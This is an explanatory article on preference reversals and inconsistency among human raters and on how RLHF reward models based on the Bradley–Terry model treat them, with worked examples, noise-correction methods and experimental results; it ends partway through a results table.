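# Preference reversals in human raters and what reward models should do with them

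## What a preference reversal is, and how reward models learn from comparisons

A preference reversal occurs when a person's ranking of two options reverses with the context or the way the question is asked, though nothing relevant about the options has changed. In the standard example, one bet gives a 28/36 chance of winning $10 and another gives a 3/36 chance of winning $100. When offered a choice between them, most people take the first. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most put a higher price on the second. The bets pay almost the same on average ($7.78 and $8.33), so a person could reasonably favour either, but it is harder to defend favouring one when choosing and the other when pricing.

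AI developers now rely on similar judgments to train chatbots. People called raters judge a chatbot's answers, and developers use those judgments to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It normally treats each answer as having one fixed value, which the raters' judgments reveal with some error. If raters reverse their preferences as people do with the bets, an answer's score depends partly on how the developer asked for the judgments.

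### Three assumptions that choices can break

An elicitation mode is a way of asking for a judgment, such as having a rater choose between two answers, rate them one at a time, rank several or name a price. *Procedure invariance* is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. A rater violates it by picking answer A over answer B when they appear side by side, but giving B five out of five and A four when each appears alone. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) identified the failure of procedure invariance as the main cause of the reversals with bets.

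*Transitivity* means that a rater who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Suppose a rater instead prefers A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the answers agrees with all of them. A single cycle may be a slip, because people don't respond identically every time. The usual condition for repeated choices is therefore weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A also beats C at least half the time.

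*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) concerns what else is on offer. Adding a third option should leave the relative odds of choosing the first two unchanged. If a rater picks A twice as often as B, then A should still get twice as many picks as B after answer C joins the list, however many picks C takes from both. A rater breaks IIA if C is a clumsier version of B and makes B look good enough to overtake A. (Voting theorists use the same name for a condition on how a group's ranking responds to new candidates, and in simulations in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) RLHF violated that condition.)

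A rater can violate one of these assumptions and satisfy the others. For example, a rater's preferences can form a cycle even when the question is always asked the same way, and adding a third answer can shift the odds between A and B without changing which one the rater is more likely to choose.

### One inconsistent rater, or several who disagree

Procedure invariance, transitivity and IIA are stated here for a single person, but a dataset of comparisons usually pools judgments from many people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable raters may disagree about the same pair of answers. Neither has reversed a preference, but once a developer pools their judgments, the disagreement can look exactly like inconsistency in a single rater.

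Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's preferences are transitive. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

IIA can fail in the same way. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine a population in which half the people love dogs, half love cats, and each person picks a message that names their favourite pet. They split evenly between "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added, the cat-lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", so "dog" gets 1/2 of the choices and the other two get 1/4 each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" go from even to two to one, even though nobody's favourite pet has changed.

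A researcher can find inconsistency within a rater only by asking the same person related questions. Pairwise choices pooled across raters can't reveal it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result that such choices aren't even enough to identify the types of rater in a mixed crowd, which requires raters to rank three or more answers.

The two problems also call for different remedies. When raters disagree, someone has to decide whose preferences should count, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that ordinary reward fitting can act as a hidden rule for weighing one group's wishes against another's. A fairer voting rule does not help when a single rater is inconsistent, because the problem is then deciding which of that person's two judgments to believe, if either.

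### From a rater's pick to a trained chatbot

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers take a prompt, such as a request for a short poem about a goldfish, and generate two answers. A rater reads both and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to tell which of two poems is better than to write a good one.

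Raters can often do more than pick the better answer. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that requires the rater to favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce these responses to a record of which answer won. Some also collect ratings of single answers, but they usually keep these as side information and train on the comparisons. Lambert adds that few people have studied how small changes to the interface affect what raters do. This gap matters for procedure invariance because the interface is the elicitation mode.

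Developers then build the reward model, usually by copying the instruction-following model and adding a small final layer that outputs one number. The reward model takes a prompt and one answer as input, and the number is that answer's score, r. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. After that, it can score answers that no rater has read.

In the last step, the chatbot generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and further training can favour answers that it scores too highly by mistake. In the notation of Raheja and Pochhi, training maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the chatbot has drifted.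 At the optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a modest difference in score can almost entirely determine which answer users get.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from picks to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

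P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. The probability never reaches 100%, so raters are expected to pick the lower-scoring answer sometimes.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the logistic loss, averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset:

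loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The table gives the win rate for several gaps, and the loss from one pick that goes with the scores or against them.

| Score gap | Win rate of the higher-scoring answer | Loss if the rater picks it | Loss if the rater picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
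| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When a reward model scores one response far above another, a rater's choice of the higher-scored response adds almost nothing to the loss, while a choice of the lower-scored one adds slightly more than the gap between the scores. If raters pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the loss on that pair is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. This is true whether the other 27 picks came from raters who disagreed or from the same raters on a different day.

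### What a single score rules out

If A beats B and B beats C, each more than half the time, the formula requires r_A to exceed r_B and r_B to exceed r_C. Then r_A must exceed r_C, so A must also beat C more than half the time. A cycle, in which C beats A more than half the time, would also require r_C to exceed r_A, which is impossible. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this one of its main objections to reward models.

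The Bradley–Terry formula requires more than transitivity, because score gaps add up. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and A must beat C 88% of the time. If raters prefer A to C only 75% of the time, their preferences contain no cycle, but the formula still cannot match them exactly.

A reward model that scores several qualities separately still cannot represent a cycle if it then adds the scores together. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes this point about ArmoRM, which scores several dimensions of an answer and combines them into a total. A general preference model can represent a cycle because it predicts the outcome of each pair directly instead of giving each answer its own score. Early versions needed a lot of computation to run, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number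 of answers.

IIA follows from the same formula when there are more than two answers, because each answer's share of the picks is proportional to exp(r). Dividing A's share by B's gives exp(r_A − r_B), which doesn't depend on the other answers. In the pet example, equal scores for "dog", "cat" and "feline" give each word a third of the picks, so adding a synonym for "cat" lowers the share for "dog" from a half to a third. Xu and colleagues consider this flaw slight when raters compare two answers at a time, but find that it can cause serious problems when raters choose from longer lists.

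A standard reward model also assumes procedure invariance, because its input contains only the prompt and one answer. It therefore gives that answer the same score regardless of which scale the rater used, how the instructions worded the question, or what other answers were on the screen.

The case for a single score predates RLHF. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, then one utility function can represent them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists what RLHF takes from this tradition, starting with the assumptions that human preferences exist and can be measured. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for raters, because their preferences drift over time and shift with the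 framing of the question. The evidence for this is much stronger for some axioms than for others, and Lambert's own textbook calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well.

### Where comparisons are still in use in 2026

Comparisons dominated the later stages of training when ChatGPT appeared, but they no longer do. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, developers now train directly on the result of the check. According to Lambert, most of the recent innovation has been in this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and in related training for reasoning. Developers still rely mainly on preferences when no answer can be verified as correct, such as when judging tone or the quality of a poem.

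NVIDIA's published training recipes use both methods. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained first on checkable tasks, then on software engineering, and then with RLHF to improve how it interacts with users. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a separate "alignment teacher" model trained mainly through RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data.

Some developers now use a judge model as the reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a judge trained on human preference data to compare every pair of answers to a prompt. Because such a judge scores two answers together, its verdicts could in principle form a cycle. NVIDIA then combined the verdicts into a reward for each answer, which put the answers in a single order.

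Leaderboards rely on comparisons too. On the website Arena, visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns these votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Lambert puts Arena's revenue in 2026 at about $100 million a year, some eight months after it began selling evaluations to companies.

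Lambert reports that nobody outside the companies building the leading models knows how much of their comparison data comes from humans rather than AI, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders therefore have little way to measure how often a given model's raters contradict themselves.

### Four views of the inconsistency

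A rater may rank A above B in one setting and B above A in another. How a developer should handle this reversal depends on why it happens. It may be random error around a stable preference, in which case collecting more judgments and averaging them sensibly will recover the preference. It may be a predictable distortion, in which habits and framings push the rater's report of a real preference in a known direction, and a model of the distortion could correct for them. It may be real information, because what people want depends on context and can even run in a cycle, so a single score discards part of it. Or there may be no preference to recover. Slovic (1995) raised this possibility in *The construction of preference*, asking in what sense preferences exist if the order of the same options changes with how the question is asked.

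## The view that inconsistency is random error

The simplest explanation of a reversal is that the rater made a mistake. On this view, each rater has a stable ranking of the answers, but sometimes skims a paragraph or misses a factual error, and so judges an answer better or worse than they normally would. Such a mistake can easily change the pick when two answers are close, but rarely does when one is far better. The ranking itself doesn't change, so a developer who collects enough labels (recorded picks) can recover it. Some economists have explained the reversals seen with bets in the same way.

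This view is appealing partly because it needs few assumptions. It explains why a rater can be firm about one pair and waver on another, without supposing that raters have systematic leanings or want different things at different times. Most reward models already rely on it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says that the field has often unconsciously adopted the usual assumption that each label is a random draw with a probability set by the scores.

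### From Thurstone to reward models

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's value to a person fluctuates around a fixed average, and that the person picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, as Thurstone assumed, and have the same spread σ for both options, the chance of picking A over B is Φ((r_A − r_B)/(σ√2)), where r_A and r_B are the average values and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Engineers still use this form. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes its role in methods that tune something hard to measure, such as the comfort of a car's suspension, from a small number of comparisons.

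In 1959, R. Duncan Luce started from a rule about choices instead of a theory of errors. Under Luce's rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its fixed weight, which implies IIA. The economist Daniel McFadden connected the two approaches with a model he developed in the early 1970s. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) places this model in Thurstone's family, but its errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Paul Christiano and colleagues brought the resulting formula into AI training in 2017, when they used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) traces today's use of the Bradley–Terry model to that work.

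The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which P(ε ≤ g) = exp(−e^(−g)). Suppose a rater perceives each answer's value as U = r + ε, with an independent Gumbel error for each answer, and picks the larger U. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses a short route from there to Luce's rule:

1. Define T = e^(−U) for each answer. If ε is Gumbel, then e^(−ε) follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, so T_A follows one with rate e^(r_A). An exponential distribution describes the wait for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment.
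2. A larger U means a smaller T, so the rater picks A exactly when A's wait is shorter than B's.
3. When two such events have rates a and b, the one with rate a comes first with probability a/(a + b).

Substituting the rates gives

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

which is the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two answers, the same race gives Luce's rule.

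When raters compare two answers, the choice of error distribution matters little. Normal errors with the same variance as Gumbel errors give a win rate of 71% instead of 73% for a score gap of 1, and both give 95% for a gap of 3. Whether the errors are independent matters more. If two answers share most of their wording, a rater's error about one probably carries over to the other, and the errors partly cancel in the comparison. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports departures from Luce's rule in Arena's votes between similar models.

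The formula also doesn't specify what ε represents. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) interprets it as a private taste that differs from person to person. On that reading, picking the lower-scoring answer shows disagreement rather than error.

### The arithmetic of random flips

Gumbel errors make close pairs harder to judge. Other slips have nothing to do with closeness, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose this kind of slip flips a label with probability e, whatever the pair. If A's true win rate is p, then A wins a label either when the rater meant A and no flip occurred, or when the rater meant B and one did:

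observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If response A's true win rate is 80% and 10% of labels flip at random, the developer sees a win rate of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 74%. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 24. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e, so flips can't reverse the order unless more than half the labels flip.

Random flips distort the scores. If 10% of labels are flipped, an 80% preference shows up as 74%, and the corresponding score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion, so rescaling all the scores doesn't correct the distortion. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, which under Bradley–Terry means they prefer A to C 94% of the time. After the flips, the developer sees 74%, 74% and 85%. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two 74% rates predicts 89% for A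 against C, so the labels don't fit the model even though the raters' true preferences fit it perfectly.

### What repetition buys

If errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable with every pair of labels added. The table shows how often the majority picks the wrong answer.

| Labels on the pair | True win rate 60% | True win rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
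| 5 | 32% | 6% |
| 25 | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 2% | practically never |

Five labels are usually enough to show which response raters prefer in a fairly clear pair, but they help little with a close one. At a flip rate of 10%, a true 60% preference appears as 58%, and the majority of 101 labels is wrong about 5% of the time instead of 2%. To make up for a flip rate of e, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 56% more when e is 10%.

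Public datasets have far fewer than 101 labels per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required three to five raters for each of NVIDIA's pairs, and MultiPref has four. But a reward model can also learn from repetition across pairs. If it trains on thousands of pairs in which only one answer is accurate, it can learn that raters value accuracy, even with one label per pair. This is probably the best reason to think that ordinary datasets are large enough, provided the errors are random.

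### How often raters agree

A direct test of wavering is to give the same rater the same pair twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If a rater picks the favoured answer with probability p each time, two picks agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement corresponds to a p of 80%. This estimate slightly overstates the wavering, because switching from a preference to "about the same" also counted as disagreement.

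Agreement was 74% when the rater had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when it was only "slightly better". Random error around a stable ranking should produce this pattern, but the sample is small, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Figures for agreement between different raters are easier to find. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 sampled pairs and gives 60–75% as a comparison. *GDPval* (2025) reports 71% among professionals who compared work from their own occupations and averaged over an hour per comparison, so haste isn't the only cause of disagreement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fresh human labels matched the dataset's verified labels between 76% and 81% of the time.

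These figures are only slightly above the 68% for people re-judging their own pairs. If people agree with themselves little more often than they agree with one another, much of the disagreement in preference datasets could come from individual raters wavering. This comparison is only a hint, because the tasks differ so much.

Ties can make agreement look much worse than it is. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two raters gave the same verdict on only 44% of pairs, but they contradicted each other on only 10%, because most of the mismatches involved a tie. The number of options also affects agreement. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four options for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items, and two of the three agreed on another 53%. On average, any two raters agreed 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

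Developers can also raise agreement by writing clearer instructions. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), this increased unanimous judgments of correctness from 61% to 75%, which suggests that some of the error came from unclear instructions. Other gains come from discarding labels. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but its developers first kept only the three labels on each pair that agreed most and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 before quality checks to 0.71 afterward. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) still found that raters favoured opposite answers on 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs, after setting aside ties and slight preferences.

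*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports a result that fits random error poorly, from a comparison of expert and crowdworker verdicts on MultiPref. If raters make more errors when answers are close in quality, the two groups should disagree most when the models that wrote the answers are similar in quality. They disagreed on 48% of pairs in the third with the most closely matched models and 51% in the third with the most widely separated models. However, the pairs were grouped by the models' average quality, and a weak model can still write a good answer to a particular prompt.

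### Methods that treat disagreement as noise

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates without knowing any correct answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority verdicts. It then scores each rater against the guess, revises the guess by giving more weight to the raters who scored well, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose two raters who are each right 60% of the time pick A, and one who is right 90% of the time picks B. The likelihood of these picks is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, B now has an 80% chance of being better, even though most raters picked A.

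In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to MultiPref. They estimated that raters report the true verdict (A, B or tie) 65% of the time on average. They then used the inferred labels for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and gave extra weight to pairs where reliable raters agreed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a Qwen model it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though another benchmark showed a small gain. They also tried HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so they used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. The resulting reliability scores may help training, but they don't describe individual raters.

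Extensions change what the method estimates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label is 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each rater's reliability while training the chatbot, using the flip formula with a separate e for each rater. Removing bad raters may not achieve much, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency in a dataset of harm judgments varied gradually across raters, with no distinct bad group.

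Other methods leave the labels alone and change the loss. Label smoothing treats each pick as slightly uncertain:

loss = −(1 − e) log P(chosen beats rejected) − e log P(rejected beats chosen)

This stops the reward model from pushing scores apart without limit, but it doesn't undo flips. With e at 10%, an observed win rate of 74% leads the model to predict 69%, even further from the true 80%. A noise-corrected loss subtracts the flipped part instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, where L is the ordinary loss:

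corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(chosen, rejected) − e L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

If e is right, this brings the 74% back to 80%. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the flip formula inside the logarithm. Apart from a constant, their loss for a reward model is

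loss = −log(e + (1 − 2e) · P(chosen beats rejected))

With e at 10%, this loss can't exceed 2.3, however badly the scores disagree with a label. The ordinary loss has no upper limit, so a few flipped labels can shift the scores a lot.

To test a reward model, Wang and colleagues generated 20 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and had GPT-5 compare it with the original model's default answer. They used a small Llama model and two datasets, each with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels deliberately flipped. Averaged over these conditions, the selected answer won 79.4% of the time with the new loss, 75.7% with label smoothing and 75.5% with the ordinary loss. With no added flips, the new loss beat the ordinary loss by 1.4 points on dialogue and 3.4 on summaries. The largest gain, 8.4 points, came on summaries when the researchers had flipped 40% of the labels at random.

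All these losses depend on a flip rate that nobody can observe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts real rates mostly at 5–20%, while Wang and colleagues cite 20–40%. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the rate does no harm, but their proof assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly better. If the true win rate is 80% and a 10% flip rate reduces it to 74%, a developer who sets the assumed flip rate e at 20% recovers a win rate of 90%. At 26% or above, the model still ranks the two answers correctly but treats a divided preference as unanimous. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair, which is more realistic but gives the developer more to estimate.

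Margins add the strength of a preference to the loss, which becomes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where σ is the logistic function and m is larger for stronger preferences. A rating of "much better" therefore requires a wider score gap than "slightly better". Because raters use such scales differently, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger. The score gap on the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one. In a version built on DPO, this predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the next-best method. But the strength comparisons came from AI-generated scores, so the result doesn't show that human raters would make such comparisons consistently.

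### When the errors do not cancel

Repeated labeling works only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong on the pair, and if the raters' errors are independent. If the errors of any two raters on a pair have a correlation of only 0.1, 101 labels carry about as much information as 9 independent ones, and no number of labels can carry more than 10 independent ones would.

Errors that lean one way are worse than random errors. Suppose A is better, but 60% of raters pick B because they share a mistaken habit. The table above then applies in reverse: the majority of 25 labels is wrong 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. More labels make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Reliability models don't help, because they score raters by their agreement with the emerging consensus. A careful rater who keeps picking A gets a low score and loses influence.

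Developers can make some lopsided errors harmless. If raters tend to favour whichever answer appears first, randomising the order makes this habit help each answer as often as it hurts it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this for pairwise data. Randomising the order can't remove an error caused by something in the answer itself, such as undue credit for a confident tone.

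Shared errors are hard to demonstrate from labels alone. Jha looked at 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Errors shared within each group could produce this result, but so could independent errors. If all four raters independently pick the better answer 80% of the time, the groups will choose opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where each group is unanimous. Groups of 25 would be a much better test, because at 80% accuracy their majorities would almost never conflict by chance.

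The same data also show errors cancelling out. Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Jha calculates that with ten models, switching groups would change at least one position 86% of the time, so the match is partly due to the small number of models. Two groups that share a bias would also produce matching rankings. To detect that bias, a researcher needs evidence from outside the labels, such as a check of which answer is accurate or an experiment that changes one feature of an answer without changing its quality.

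## The view that raters distort a real preference in predictable ways

Errors that lean one way defeat majority voting, but a developer who knows which way they lean, and how far, can correct them. Suppose raters value an accurate, cautious answer A one point above a careless answer B, but B's confident tone makes it seem two points better than it is. B then seems one point better than A and wins 73% of comparisons. If b is the boost from tone,

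P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A + b)))

A developer who knows that b is 2 can subtract it from B's apparent lead of 1 and find that A is really ahead by 1.

On this view, raters have a preference worth learning, but they report it with a systematic distortion. For example, one explanation of the reversals with bets is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they name a price than when they choose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes another possible case, in which raters are distressed by working conditions they share. This could bias many of their judgments in the same direction, and the reward model could pass that bias on to the chatbot. The paper's argument is based on illustrative numbers, not measurements.

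A developer can include the distortion in the model of the rater, or change the rater's task to reduce it.

### The Boltzmann rule and its limits

Most models of human feedback start from the Boltzmann rule, named after the physicist. It is Luce's rule with a dial for consistency:

P(choose A) = exp(β r_A) / (sum of exp(β r) over all the options)

Here β is the rationality parameter, which is unrelated to the β in the drift penalty. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. With two answers and a score gap of 1, the person picks the better one 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Developers who would otherwise fit a single β lose nothing by fixing it at 1, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every score.

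The rule accounts for random mistakes but not for bias. With any positive β, the better answer is chosen more than half the time, so a reward model fitted to the example above will score B higher. Using a single β also treats every comparison as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. When the two scores are equal, a comparison with a β of 0.2 pushes them apart one fifth as strongly as one with a β of 1. This reduces the effect of biased comparisons, but it can't make a choice of B count as evidence for A. If nearly all the relevant comparisons favour confident answers, the reward model will still learn to score those answers higher.

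The rule is also a poor description of limited human reasoning, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need to know the exact value of every option (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026). In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that realistic models must also vary with the person, the setting and time. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than a casual phone user does, and anyone's motivation can flag during a long session. They concede that such models will probably make learning harder. Simple models are popular largely because they keep the problem tractable.

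### What a rater is judging: reward or regret

A developer can keep the Boltzmann rule and still misread raters by being wrong about what they judge. The best-known demonstration is *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which studied how people compare two short stretches of behaviour in a driving game. The usual assumption was that people prefer the stretch with the higher *partial return*, the total reward collected during it.

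Suppose two vehicles start four steps from a goal, and each step has a reward of −1. One moves two steps towards the goal, and the other moves two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will be evenly split between them. Most people would favour the first vehicle because it gets closer to the goal.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When the outcome of each move is certain,

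regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total possible from the end)

The first vehicle's regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends six steps from the goal, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. If regret replaces reward in the logistic formula, and lower regret is better, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first vehicle is 98%.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because only the second has incurred a penalty so far, but the second has the lower regret.

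The choice of preference model affects what a developer can learn, even from unlimited data. Suppose the developer fits a reward of +1 per step instead of −1. The partial-return model predicts the same preferences between stretches of equal length, because the added 2 per step cancels out, but the best strategy is now to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best strategies if people judge by regret, and that partial return lacks this guarantee in several common settings.

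To see which model fits real people, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the rules of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two. Each worker then compared 40–50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 judgments from 50 people. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57, which means it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%. The loss was 0.62 for partial return (about 54%) and 0.69 for a coin flip (50%). Regret fits better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

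The regret model's practical advantage appeared mainly in small samples. With about 18 to 90 judgments, the reward functions it learned led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial-return model. With 181 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. Without them, that model did worse than random driving.

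The regret formula reduces to partial return when raters compare whole answers to the same prompt, because both answers start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. The distinction matters when raters judge part of a longer task, such as the first few steps an AI agent takes towards fixing a program. Even a careful rater who rewards sensible steps will then disagree systematically with a reward model that counts results so far.

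### Changing the task instead of the model

Any formula for how people judge will be somewhat wrong, so a developer might try to make people judge the way the formula requires. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this, mostly in the same delivery game. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to a control group or a group steered towards one of the two models.

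The first intervention displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. This is only a proof of concept, because outside a game nobody knows the true rewards. The second trained people to work out the relevant quantity, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and then asked about it directly. For example, people trained on partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far". The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret).

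Two follow-ups made the conditions harder. One trained people in the delivery game and tested them in a space game with different rewards. The other reworded the question in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that led to random places. This randomness makes regret differ from a third quantity, the change in expected return, which also counts good or bad luck. For example, a winning lottery ticket scores well on the change in expected return even if buying it was unwise.

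The table shows how often people's answers matched a strict version of the target model, which always favours the path with the better number.

| Intervention | Target | People (steered / control) | Match in control group | Match in steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
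| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reword, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reword, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

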